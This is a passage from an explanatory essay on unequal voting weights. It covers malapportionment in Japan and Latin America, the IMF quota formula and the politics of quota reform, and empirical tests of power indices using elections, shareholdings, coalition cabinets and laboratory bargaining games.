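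$$\Delta D_0 = \sum_j \overline{b_j}\,\Delta\!\ln\frac{b_j}{w_j} + \sum_j \overline{\ln\frac{b_j}{w_j}}\,\Delta b_j + \sum_j \overline{D_j}\,\Delta b_j + \sum_j \overline{b_j}\,\Delta D_j$$

A bar marks the average over the two elections, and $\Delta$ marks the change between them. The first term mainly reflects changes in how many seats each province has. The second and third reflect people moving between provinces, and the fourth reflects changes within provinces.

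For example, suppose two provinces each have half the people and half the seats. If one grows to 60 percent of the population and the seats do not change, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.0201. The second term contributes 0.0203 and the first about −0.0001. If the legislature then divides the seats 60 to 40, the first term is −0.0201 and the divergence returns to zero.

Kamahara and colleagues label the first and fourth terms political and the other two demographic. But the fourth term also changes when people move between districts within a province, even if the boundaries stay the same. It can be split further only if each province keeps the same number of districts. A rise in malapportionment that the formula attributes entirely to migration may also still be a political choice, since a legislature that benefits from old boundaries can choose not to redraw them.

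### Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Chile

Japan reallocated seats in its lower house in 1967, 1976, 1986, 1993, 2000, 2003 and 2014. Kamahara and colleagues analyse 1958 to 1969 and 1972 to 2014 separately, because Okinawa's return from American rule in 1972 added a prefecture. Inequality tended to grow between reforms as people moved between prefectures, and most reforms reduced it without coming close to equality. The 1967 reform improved the division of seats among prefectures but made districting within them slightly worse. The 2000 reform increased inequality because it cut only seats filled by proportional representation in large regional blocs.

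In 1996 Japan replaced its multi-member districts with single-member ones, alongside the regional blocs, and inequality from districting fell. Samuels and Snyder found that, across countries, single-member districts are associated with more malapportionment. Both findings can be true, but the Japanese case shows that a comparison of countries at one date may not predict a reform's effect in one of them.

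Japan's courts use the largest-to-smallest ratio. The Supreme Court held that the boundaries were in an "unconstitutional situation" based on ratios of 2.43 in the 2012 election and 2.13 in 2014. The ratio is easy to calculate and explain, which helps in court. But Kamahara and colleagues argue that it leads the authorities to correct the most and least crowded prefectures and neglect the rest. The ratio can then fall while most voters see no improvement.

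American courts have not settled on a single index or threshold for every case. In *Malapportionment* (2025), Wodak reads the Supreme Court's decisions as requiring rough rather than exact equality across a broad range of elections, and notes that many justices and commentators consider this principle vague or even meaningless. An index can't be used to determine how much inequality still counts as rough equality.

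Kamahara's *The Malapportionment-Generating Process in Latin America* applies the decomposition to three countries with a history of favouring rural areas. Brazil gives each state at least 8 and at most 70 seats. A military government introduced the ceiling in 1977, when it affected only São Paulo, a centre of opposition. Brazil did not reallocate seats during the study period, 1990 to 2018, and inequality stayed well above the international average of 0.02.

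Argentina didn't reallocate its seats between 1989 and 2021 either, yet its inequality declined in most elections because population changes brought the provinces' shares of the population closer to their shares of seats. This is negative drift, in which the gap shrinks without reform, though Argentina's is still large. Some of the gap comes from a guaranteed minimum of five seats per province. Tierra del Fuego qualified for the minimum when it became a province, which enlarged the chamber from 254 seats to 257, according to *La desigualdad del voto en Argentina*.

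In Chile, measured inequality jumped at the 2013 election. Kamahara used registered voters as the benchmark, and Chile had just made registration automatic, which added many young people to the rolls. The jump probably reflects the change in registration more than any movement of people. Samuels and Snyder mostly use total population, which would have avoided this problem but counts children and others who can't vote. Anyone measuring drift has to use the same definition throughout or recalculate the earlier years.

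Chile then replaced 60 two-member districts with 28 larger ones and increased the number of deputies from 120 to 155. Inequality fell sharply at the next election, in 2017. According to research that Kamahara cites, the governing parties mostly wanted to avoid difficult negotiations over which of them could run candidates in each district, rather than to make representation more equal.

### Who benefits, and how much power they gain

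None of these indices shows whether the over-represented districts vote for the left or the right. Beramendi and colleagues found that in almost half of the legislatures they studied, over-represented districts had more left-wing voters. The less populated regions of Mexico and Peru are strongholds of the left, for example, while under-represented Madrid votes conservative. Many political scientists had expected conservatives to benefit, since rural elites often designed the rules. In the United States, Ansolabehere and Snyder (2003) found that urban and suburban voters were heavily under-represented in state legislatures before the mid-1960s.

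To measure the effect, Beramendi and colleagues calculate the average voter's position on economic policy twice, weighting districts once by seats and once by population. The difference is the bias due to malapportionment. They then compare it with the total distance between voters and legislators, which also reflects electoral rules such as the number of seats per district. In more than half of the lower-chamber elections, malapportionment accounted for only about a tenth of the total, and in one case out of ten it accounted for more than half. Its role was larger in upper chambers. These estimates rest on the crude assumption that all of a party's voters share the party's position, though the researchers also check their results against surveys of individual voters in Spain.

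A high index doesn't imply a large political bias. If over-represented and under-represented districts vote alike, even a badly malapportioned chamber will have much the same party balance as a fairly apportioned one.

Seats per person also don't directly measure voting power. Each of the four districts on map 1 has one legislator with one vote, so the legislators have equal voting power. The largest district has 3.5 times as many people as the smallest. By the square-root law, a person in the smallest district is about 1.9 times as likely to decide the result as a person in the largest. That ratio rises to 3.5 if the probability of a yes vote is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

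De Mouzon and colleagues found the same dependence in earlier work on the US Electoral College. They calculated each citizen's chance of deciding a presidential election under three models of how people vote. In all three, the most favoured citizens had about three times the chance of the least favoured, but the states where they lived differed between models.

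## Economic statistics: the gap between IMF quotas and economic size

The IMF has no single benchmark for voting weights comparable to the population count a parliament can use. Its members agree that quotas, the subscriptions that largely determine their votes, should reflect their positions in the world economy, but they disagree about how to measure those positions. The IMF's founding treaty requires a review of quotas at least every five years but does not specify a measure. Since 2008 the IMF has used a formula that calculates a quota share for each member from four economic statistics. The formula only guides the negotiations that determine members' actual shares.

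### The formula

Each of the four terms is a member's percentage of the world total, as Colodenco and colleagues explain:

| Term | Weight | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, $Y$ | 50% | Output, blended from 60 percent GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent GDP at purchasing-power parity | Average of 3 years |
| Openness, $O$ | 30% | Receipts from other countries plus payments to them, for goods, services, income and transfers | Average of 5 years |
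| Variability, $V$ | 15% | Swings in current receipts and net capital flows around their trend | 13 years |
| Reserves, $R$ | 5% | Official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets | Average of 12 months |

Variability takes the most work to calculate of the variables in the IMF's quota formula. IMF staff add a country's current receipts to its net capital flows for each of 13 years, use a centred three-year average as the trend, and measure the standard deviation from it. A country whose foreign earnings swing widely is more likely to need a loan, and this variable gives it a larger quota.

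Suppose a country has 10 percent of world GDP at market rates and 15 percent at purchasing-power parity, along with 8 percent of world openness, 6 percent of variability and 20 percent of reserves. Its GDP term is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 15 = 12$, and its weighted sum is

$$x = 0.5 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.15 \times 6 + 0.05 \times 20 = 10.3$$

With purchasing-power GDP alone the sum would be 11.8, and with market GDP alone it would be 9.3.

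The last step is compression. The IMF raises every member's sum to the power 0.95 and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

$$c_i = \frac{x_i^{0.95}}{\sum_j x_j^{0.95}}$$

This shifts a little calculated share from the largest members to the smallest. If one member's sum is 100 times another's, its calculated share is 79 times as large.

The benchmark always lags the economy by a few years. The IMF (2025) updated the data in September 2025 to cover 2011 to 2023, so the GDP term now averages 2021 to 2023. The previous update covered 2010 to 2022, and its GDP term averaged 2020 to 2022. Colodenco and colleagues, who use the previous update, would exclude 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic hit emerging and developing economies harder on average, which lowers those economies' calculated shares.

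### From quotas to votes

Quota shares aren't quite voting weights, because every member also gets the same number of basic votes. These make up 5.502 percent of all votes, so for a member with quota share $q$ in a body of 191, the voting weight in percent is

$$w = 0.94498\,q + \frac{5.502}{191}$$

Basic votes raise a member's share of the votes above its share of the quotas if its quota share is below the average of 0.52 percent. Namibia has 0.04 percent of the quotas and 0.07 percent of the votes, while the United States has 17.43 percent of the quotas and about 16.5 percent of the votes. Nigeria's quota share is almost exactly average, so it neither gains nor loses.

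Basic votes have also drifted as a share of the total, rising from 11.3 percent when the IMF began to about 16 percent in the late 1950s, as new countries joined while quotas stayed the same. Each member's number of basic votes was fixed, so later quota increases reduced their share to about 2 percent before the 2008 reform raised it to the present figure. Restoring the original 11.3 percent today would help small countries but move China further from its benchmark. Namibia's voting weight would rise to about 0.09 percent, China's would fall from 6.08 to 5.74 percent, and the United States would have 15.5 percent.

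### Out-of-lineness

The IMF's name for the gap between the two kinds of quota share is out-of-lineness. It is the calculated quota share minus the actual one, so a positive number means that a member has less than the formula would give it. Colodenco and colleagues' results for ten groups of members are, in percent of all quotas:

| Group | Members | Actual share | Calculated share | Out-of-lineness |
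|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 17.43 | 14.78 | −2.65 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 21 | 26.48 | 22.07 | −4.40 |
| Japan | 1 | 6.47 | 4.34 | −2.13 |
| Other advanced economies | 14 | 11.19 | 12.41 | +1.22 |
| China | 1 | 6.40 | 14.61 | +8.21 |
| Other emerging and developing Asia | 29 | 6.58 | 9.05 | +2.47 |
| Emerging Europe | 15 | 6.41 | 6.45 | +0.04 |
| Middle East and Central Asia | 31 | 7.61 | 7.11 | −0.50 |
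| Sub-Saharan Africa | 45 | 3.53 | 2.72 | −0.80 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 32 | 7.92 | 6.46 | −1.46 |

The positive and negative gaps each total 11.94 points, so the half-sum index is about 12 percent. China's gap alone is more than two-thirds that size.

The index is higher when calculated by country than by group, because excesses and shortfalls within a group cancel out. The euro area and Britain together are 4.4 points over their calculated share, but eight of the 21 countries are under theirs, including Luxembourg and Ireland. The 15 countries with the largest shortfalls are together 13.9 points short, so the country-level index is at least 13.9 percent.

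For 142 of the 190 countries in the data, the gap between quota share and calculated share is no more than a tenth of a percentage point in either direction, and the 15 countries with the largest gaps account for 70 percent of the total. But a tenth of a point is a lot for a country whose quota share is only a twentieth of a point. Vietnam has the highest ratio of calculated share to quota share, though another member has the largest gap. Vietnam has 0.24 percent of the quotas, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and a calculated share of about 0.77 percent, or 3.2 times as much. The ratio is 2.5 for Luxembourg and 2.3 for China.

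IMF members last redistributed quotas through a reform they agreed on in 2010, which took effect in January 2016. The gap between quotas and economic size has grown since then and, according to Colodenco and colleagues, is now larger than it was before the reform.

### A benchmark that members bargained over

Out-of-lineness is a measurement in the narrow sense that anyone with the data and the formula will get the same numbers, but the weights in the formula are not themselves measured. In 1944 the IMF's founders considered national income, reserves, trade and fluctuations in exports, which made the exercise look technical. Colodenco and colleagues, citing a 2006 paper by Murilo Portugal, write that the large economies had already reached a political agreement on their shares, and that the drafters chose the variables and weights to fit it.

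Colodenco and colleagues openly do something similar. They look for a formula that raises the share of emerging and developing economies while letting the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and preventing China from gaining one. One of their two proposals gives GDP 85 percent of the weight and variability 15 percent, and drops openness and reserves. The other keeps openness at 15 percent and drops variability and reserves. Both compress the results more strongly, with exponents of 0.903 and 0.905. At 0.903, a member whose sum is 100 times another's would get 64 times its share. Choosing weights by their results is a reasonable way to find a deal that can pass, but any later gap between shares and the formula would then partly measure how far shares are from an old compromise.

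A member's measured economic size depends heavily on the choice of GDP measure. Purchasing-power parity gives a higher GDP than market rates for 142 of 190 members, mostly poorer ones, and a lower one for about a quarter. Market-rate GDP also fluctuates with exchange rates, so a country's share can fall sharply in a year when its economy grew normally. But members pay their subscriptions in actual money, so market-rate GDP is arguably the better guide to what they can afford.

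China's IMF quota share is below its share of the world economy whichever measure is used, though the size of the gap varies. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) puts the country at 3.6 percent of world GDP at market prices in 2000 and 17.7 percent in 2024. Market-price GDP, purchasing-power output and the IMF formula would each give China more than twice its current quota share.

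Whether the United States is over- or under-represented depends on the measure. Under the IMF's quota formula, it is the most over-represented member, by 2.65 percentage points, but the Congressional Research Service finds it under-represented relative to its share of market GDP. The service explains that American governments accepted a smaller share, as long as they kept the veto, because it made room for new members and cost less money. An American official who describes the country's share as generous restraint and a Brazilian official who calls it excessive can therefore both cite official statistics.

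The gap between rich and poor countries as groups depends just as much on the measure used. Emerging and developing economies' share of the votes is 20 percentage points below their share of world output at purchasing-power parity. Under the IMF's quota formula, the shortfall is only 8 points: they would have 46.4 percent of the quotas, and they actually have 38.4 percent. The formula gives India a quota share of about 3.6 percent, less than half its share of world output at purchasing-power parity.

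Openness accounts for part of the difference. The ten countries with the largest shares of openness hold 54 percent of the world total, and all of them except China are high-income. Openness adds receipts to payments, so a component that a factory imports, fits into a machine and exports counts twice. Money passing through a financial centre can also count twice. This probably helps explain why Switzerland, Singapore, Luxembourg and Ireland are among the eight members furthest below their calculated shares, along with China, India and Vietnam.

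Variability benefits some of the poorest regions. It has 15 percent of the weight in the quota formula but supplies 21 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's total before compression, and 22 percent for the Middle East and Central Asia. A formula based only on GDP would remove this benefit.

Even with variability included, the present formula would reduce the poorest members' share of quotas. The bottom quarter of countries by income per person has 3.44 percent of quotas and a calculated share of 2.85 percent. Forty-one of these 48 countries would lose share or see practically no change. The group would lose 17 percent of its current share, slightly more than the 15 percent the United States would lose. Emerging and developing economies other than China would together lose a quarter of a percentage point. Outside Asia, realigning quotas with the formula mostly conflicts with giving developing countries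 more say, though the two are often treated as the same demand.

A member's quota sets what it pays in, guides how much it can borrow, and determines its share of any general issue of special drawing rights, the IMF's reserve asset, as well as most of its votes. While one quota serves all these purposes, no single benchmark can suit them all. Market GDP would suit ability to pay and variability would suit need for loans, while a claim to a voice might rest on population, which isn't in the formula. Colodenco and colleagues raise the possibility of separating these roles, so that votes on governance would no longer depend on the same figure as access to money.

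### Three ways to share out an increase

Members rarely take quotas away from each other. They change quota shares when they increase total quotas, and they can divide the increase in three ways.

An equiproportional increase raises every quota by the same percentage and leaves all shares unchanged. A selective increase divides the new quotas according to the formula. An ad hoc increase goes to particular members on whatever basis the others accept, which in the 2010 reform was GDP alone. Nine of the first 16 general reviews produced an increase. According to Portugal's figures, equiproportional allocation historically accounted for 70 percent of the total, so the IMF has mostly added money in a way that preserves existing shares.

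If the total rises by a fraction $g$ and the formula decides who gets all of it, a member with actual share $q$ and calculated share $c$ ends up with a blend of the two:

$$q' = \frac{q + g\,c}{1 + g}$$

For a 50 percent increase, China's new share is $(6.40 + 0.5 \times 14.61)/1.5 = 9.14$ percent, and the American share is $(17.43 + 0.5 \times 14.78)/1.5 = 16.55$ percent. Subtracting $q'$ from $c$ gives the gap that remains:

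$$c - q' = \frac{c - q}{1 + g}$$

Every member's gap shrinks by the same proportion, here a third, and so does the half-sum index. If the formula decided only 30 percent of the increase and the rest were distributed in proportion to existing quotas, the gaps would shrink by a tenth.

An ad hoc increase can do much the same with less money. The last column below shows an invented case in which quotas rise by only 5 percent and China gets all of it:

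| Share of quotas, in percent | Now | 50% increase, equiproportional | 50% increase, by formula | 5% increase, all to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.40 | 6.40 | 9.14 | 10.86 |
| United States | 17.43 | 17.43 | 16.55 | 16.60 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 6.47 | 5.76 | 6.16 |
| Poorest quarter of members | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| Half-sum index, ten groups | 11.9 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

Because China accounts for so much of the gap, a targeted increase a tenth of the size would close nearly as much of it, and the poorest members would lose slightly less. But Vietnam's and India's shares would fall, and every other member would be asked to vote for an increase that benefits only China.

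### How the veto shapes the outcome

If actual shares matched the formula, the United States would have 13.99 percent of the vote, too little to keep its veto over changes in quotas, which require 85 percent of the votes. China would have 13.84 percent, also too little for a veto. The euro area and Britain, with about 22 percent of the quotas between them, could still block a change by voting together.

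A single 50 percent increase by formula would still leave the United States with about 15.7 percent of the votes. A second would leave it with 15.1 percent, and a third would take it below 15, assuming the calculated shares and basic votes stayed the same. So the American government can agree to one round of realignment without giving up the veto, but it has a reason to refuse a rule that repeats the increase at every review. Colodenco and colleagues quote Paulo Nogueira Batista's remark that "veto power is used to protect veto power."

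The 16th general review, concluded in December 2023, raised every member's quota by 50 percent, which left quota shares unchanged. Colodenco and colleagues call an increase without any redistribution unprecedented in recent history. Allocating the whole increase by the quota formula would have closed a third of the gap between members' actual shares and their shares under the formula.

Even this increase has been held up. No member's quota rises until members with 85 percent of the quotas have consented in writing, and in many countries that takes an act of parliament. By October 29, 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented, but the United States had not. The other 58 members still to consent had about 9.8 percent, so even if all of them had signed, the total would have reached only 82.6 percent. Congress can therefore block a change in quotas by not acting, without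 the American government having to vote against it.

A second condition concerns the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of credit lines that some members provide to the IMF. The plan is to cut these back as quotas rise, and participants who provide 90 percent of the credit must agree. By the same date, participants who provide 83.9 percent had agreed.

The IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* gives November 15, 2024 as the original deadline for consents. The Executive Board has kept extending it, and on May 8, 2026 moved it to November 15, 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The Reuters journalist David Lawder reported in April that the American spending bill passed in early March had left out the increase, and that the request had reappeared in an appendix to the fiscal 2027 budget. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on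 Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still trying to get the increase through Congress in mid-October. The delay deprives the IMF of permanent resources but doesn't change any member's share, because the increase is equiproportional.

### The Diriyah principles and the next review

Redistribution is now left to the 17th review, due by December 2028. When the 16th ended, members asked the Executive Board to develop approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, the task then shrank to producing a set of principles, due in spring 2026.

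The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the Executive Board considered in April 2026. Their preamble records that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its four criteria. It was supposed to be simple and transparent, suit the several roles of quotas, produce broadly acceptable results, and be feasible with good, timely data. Members have agreed to work on a new formula.

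The IMF text keeps formulas as a guide to quota shares, to be used "in conjunction with other considerations deemed relevant by the membership". It does not quantify its other aims of better reflecting members' economic positions, protecting the poorest and avoiding excessive change.

Under the 50 percent quota increase distributed by formula, China's share would rise by 2.7 percentage points, or 43 percent. A Chinese official could call that overdue, given the size of China's economy, and an opponent could call it excessive for a single review. Protecting the poorest members is the easiest aim to satisfy, because holding the bottom quarter at its present share would take only 0.2 percentage points from other members in that example, and about 0.6 in a complete realignment.

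The IMF's ministerial committee met on April 17, 2026. The chair's statement endorsed the principles as a milestone and called for the outstanding consents "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026). The chair issued it alone because the ministers couldn't agree on a joint statement, for the eighth time by the Bretton Woods Project's count (Bretton Woods Project, 2026).

The American position makes an early redistribution unlikely. In its written statement to the same April meeting, the United States said that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy, that any realignment must be based on a new formula, and that the case for future reviews must depend on whether the IMF needs more resources. In October Bessent repeated these points and added that the IMF has enough resources. On that view, quotas would not increase, so there would be no new quotas to give to under-represented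 members.

In September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, jointly called for a stronger voice for emerging economies, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reports that in October the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. Under the present formula, only four of the 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa would gain noticeably.

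### The World Bank

The World Bank has much the same problem. It reviews its members' shareholdings every five years, using a 2016 formula that weights GDP at 80 percent and contributions to its fund for the poorest countries at 20 percent. A government can therefore raise its calculated share by giving more to the fund, which it can't do under the IMF formula. The Congressional Research Service finds that China has the largest gap between its share of market GDP and its share of the votes at both institutions. Reforms after the 2008–2009 financial crisis made China the third-largest member by votes in each, behind the United States and Japan, but the reforms were small relative to its economic growth.

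China has gained influence in other ways. It led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016 and has 26.4 percent of the votes there. Many observers think it did so partly out of frustration with its share elsewhere. By custom, a Chinese citizen has held one of the IMF's deputy managing director posts since 2011, and a Chinese citizen has been managing director and chief administrative officer at the World Bank since 2024. Neither post adds to China's quota or votes, so its out-of-lineness does not change.

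## Recorded votes, budgets and laboratory games

The IMF rarely holds contested votes, so there is almost no voting record to compare with the power calculated for its members. Researchers testing whether such calculations predict anything have instead studied groups that leave more evidence, such as American electorates and students paid to bargain.

### Are large elections closer?

The square-root law assumes that people vote as if by coin toss, which would make large elections closer in percentage terms than small ones. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested whether large elections are closer.

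In an election with $n$ voters, one vote's chance of deciding the result is about $p(0.5)/n$, where $p(0.5)$ is the height of the probability curve for a party's vote share at an exact tie. If forecasters expect the party to win 52 percent, with a standard error of 3 points, that height is about 10.6 regardless of the number of voters. Modeling each vote as a coin toss instead gives a curve that becomes taller and narrower as the electorate grows.

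| Voters | One vote's chance, coin tosses | One vote's chance, forecast of 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 940 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,253 | 1 in 94,000 |

Under the forecast, a hundred times more voters make each vote a hundredth as likely to decide, not a tenth.

Gelman and colleagues took the margin in every state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve of the form $c\,n^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. The exponent would be −0.5 if people voted by coin toss and 0 if margins were unrelated to the number of voters. The best fit was −0.16. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its typical margin would be about a sixth of Vermont's under coin-toss voting. On the fitted curve, it is more than half of Vermont's.

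They repeated the test on elections to both chambers of American state legislatures, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. They left out races in which the loser got less than 10 percent of the vote. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

A separate forecasting model, which also allowed for each state's political leaning, estimated a voter's chance of deciding the presidency in elections between 1952 and 1992. The chance hardly depended on the size of the state, though it was slightly higher in the very smallest states because every state gets at least three electoral votes. By contrast, Banzhaf had calculated that a New Yorker had 3.312 times the power of a voter elsewhere.

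The likely reason is that opinion swings across whole regions and countries at once. To test this, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from each election and assigned the 435 congressional districts to states at random. The exponent in these shuffled elections was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if votes were independent coin tosses. The mathematics behind the square-root law is therefore sound for an electorate whose parts vote independently, but the parts of a real state don't.

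The calculated probability that one vote changes the outcome of a large election still holds when near ties lead to recounts and lawsuits, as long as the disputed range of results is narrow. Within that range, one vote slightly changes the odds at many totals instead of settling the result at one, and these small changes add up to the same probability.

Across all the elections, margins shrank roughly with the 0.1 power of size, so fair weights would be proportional to the 0.9 power of population. Groups of 1, 4 and 9 million people would get 8.5, 29.7 and 61.7 percent of the weight, much closer to their population shares than to square-root shares. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this rule and call proportional weights basically fair.

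The title of their paper claims more than the data can support. The elections show how citizens vote within a state or country, but not whether governments vote independently of each other in the EU Council or at the IMF. For voting between states, they assume that a state's power is proportional to its votes. This is accurate to within 10 percent for the Electoral College, but in ordinary IMF decisions the United States' share of power is 1.41 times its share of the votes. The test is strong evidence against square-root weights as a benchmark, but it leaves the members' calculated powers largely untested.

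### Power measured without preferences

Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected more broadly, in a series of papers on the EU between 1999 and 2001, that power indices leave out what governments want and who controls the agenda. Ministers in the Council vote on proposals drafted by the European Commission, so a small country that shares the Commission's views may usually get its way, while a large one with extreme views may rarely decide anything. Ministers also settle many questions by consensus.

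Felsenthal and Machover answer that a priori power is a different quantity from actual influence. Leech, in a passage that Gelman and colleagues quote, goes further and appeals to voters' rights, arguing that every combination of votes should count equally, whether or not it is likely, because each member is free to vote either way.

Gelman and colleagues reply that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes equally. A model in which neighbours tend to agree can apply the same rule to every voter and still make a vote's chance of deciding the outcome proportional to $1/n$. They accept that a constitution should ignore passing preferences, and nobody suggests giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because they are far from the political centre. But the pattern they found isn't a passing one, since it appeared in every electoral system they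 examined.

The a priori defence is strongest for results that need no probabilities. Luxembourg's vote could not change a result under the plain 12-vote rule, and the United States can block any IMF decision that needs 85 percent, whatever anyone prefers. The defence also holds for comparing draft rules before anyone knows who will disagree with whom, provided the analyst presents the assumption of equal likelihood as a convention.

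It doesn't cover claims about how often things happen, such as "the United States decides three-quarters of ordinary IMF votes" or "voters in large countries have more influence". A person who recommends square-root weights for an existing union also needs evidence about its voters, because those weights are meant to give real people equal influence.

Consensus is harder to deal with, because members who give way in anticipation of a ballot leave no voting record.

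### Who controls a company

Large shareholders also often get their way without a vote. Many fund managers avoid voting and put pressure on a company's managers in private. Leech's *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002) therefore tests the indices against the opinions of people who study or trade in companies. In a 1932 study of American corporations, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means put the share of votes that usually gives a minority shareholder working control at about 20 percent. The London Stock Exchange's rules put it at 30 percent.

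Leech derived criteria from these opinions for the largest shareholder's power index. The index should almost always be close to 1 if the holding is above 30 percent, often if it is between 20 and 30, and virtually never if it is below 15. The data covered shareholdings above 0.25 percent in 444 large British companies without a majority owner in 1985 or 1986. Leech calculated each index twice, first assuming that as few holders as possible owned the unobserved shares, and then assuming that those shares were spread among countless tiny holders.

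Four companies show how the indices differ, with the unobserved shares in few hands:

| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Largest holder's normalised Banzhaf index | Largest holder's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 98% | 28% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 20% | 25% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 93% | 45% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 37% | 36% |

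A shareholder with 22 percent of the votes can dominate Sun Life, where all the other shareholders are small, but not Liberty, where a rival has nearly as many votes. The Banzhaf index reflects this difference, but the Shapley–Shubik index barely does.

Leech rejects the Shapley–Shubik index for this purpose and finds the Banzhaf index consistent with the criteria. The finding on the Banzhaf index is a little generous. In the 49 companies whose largest holder had more than 30 percent, that holder's index was above 0.9 in 32 or 33, depending on how the unobserved shares are treated. That is about two-thirds rather than "almost always", although a large second shareholder explains exceptions such as Bulgin.

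The Shapley–Shubik index had little chance of passing. With one large voter among many small ones, its limit of $w/(1-w)$ gives a 30 percent holding at most about 43 percent of the power. Anyone who accepts that 30 percent normally brings control has therefore rejected the index before looking at any company. The comparison is still useful because that belief comes from people with money at stake, but it doesn't test the index against recorded decisions.

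Leech lists older tests that used political records, with mixed results. William Riker studied deputies who changed parties in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, and found no sign that they gained power, as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index. Steven Brams found that the outcomes of disagreements between the US House and Senate fitted the Banzhaf index better.

### Bargaining over a budget

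Both indices count coalitions without accounting for what each would cost to assemble. *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2001) instead assumes that members look for the cheapest one. It adapts a 1989 model by David Baron and John Ferejohn, in which a member chosen at random proposes how to divide a fixed budget. If the proposal gets enough votes, the game ends. If it fails, another proposer is chosen at random.

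A proposer keeps whatever is left after buying enough support. If a member with two votes cost more than two members with one vote each, proposers would stop choosing that member, and the member's price would fall. This competition makes expected payoffs proportional to weight.

Take the body $[4;\ 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]$, and suppose each vote costs a seventh of the budget. When the large member proposes, it buys one small member's vote and keeps 6/7. A small proposer needs three more votes, which cost 3/7 whether they come from the large member or from the other three small ones. If small proposers choose the large member three times out of four, its expected payoff is

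$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{6}{7} + \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{7} = \frac{3}{7}$$

which is exactly the price of its three votes. The large member therefore expects 43 percent of the budget, the same as its share of the votes. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 60 percent and its normalised Banzhaf index 64 percent.

The model uses minimum integer weights, the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions as the votes in the rulebook. Nassau County's 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. North Hempstead's 21 votes were therefore useless by both the model and the indices, though the two give different values for a useful vote.

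A member whose vote can never change the outcome can still gain from making proposals. In the model, where all members are equally likely to propose, Luxembourg's expected share of a budget divided by the original six-member Council is 4.8 percent, even though its Banzhaf index is zero. In reality the Commission drafted the proposals, so this figure illustrates the value of agenda control more than it estimates what Luxembourg got.

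Equal chances to propose can also give the smallest members a larger share of the payoff than of the weight when there are many large members. Montero (2016), in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, gives a condition for payoffs to be exactly proportional to weights. There must be a sufficiently rich set of winning coalitions with the lowest possible total weight, and every party must belong to at least one of them.

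Coalition governments offer a partial test. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, collected the cabinet posts of governing parties in 14 countries from 1946 to 2001. Their best-fitting line was

$$\text{share of posts} = 0.07 + 1.12\,w + 0.15\,F$$

where $w$ is the party's share of the minimum integer weights in parliament and $F$ is 1 for the party that forms the government and 0 for its partners. An extra percentage point of weight went with slightly more than one extra point of posts. Forming the government was worth about two more posts in an average cabinet of 15.

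In 36 of the parliaments, three parties had equal weights because any two of them together had a majority. The party that formed the government took 63 percent of the posts on average. The bargaining model predicts 67 percent. Gamson's law, an older rule by which partners share posts in proportion to what they bring to the coalition, predicts 50 percent. The model did less well across all the parliaments, because the bonus for forming the government was a third of the predicted size, or about half if the prime minister's post counts as three posts.

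These results support the idea of a price per vote, but Ansolabehere and colleagues did not test the power indices directly. An index measures prospects before anyone knows which coalition will form, while cabinet data show how posts were divided afterwards. Larger parties also had an advantage in the data that neither approach captures. The largest of the three equally weighted parties formed the government in 26 of the 36 cases.

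### Students dividing 120 points

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these complications because the experimenter sets the votes and the prize. For *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) recruited 160 students at the University of Nottingham to play 480 games in groups of three or four. Each group had five to ten minutes to divide 120 points, worth 3 or 4 pence each. Anybody could make a proposal at any time, and the first to get enough votes took effect. Groups and roles changed between the ten rounds.

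The experiment used three sets of rules. The table gives the strong member's points, which is to say those of the member with three votes:

| Rules | Shapley–Shubik prediction | Banzhaf prediction | Proportional to votes | Average, all rounds | Average, last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[5;\ 3, 2, 2]$ | 80 | 72 | 51 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| $[4;\ 3, 2, 2]$ | 40 | 40 | 51 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| $[5;\ 3, 2, 2, 1]$ | 50 | 50 | 45 | 59.7 | 68.9 |

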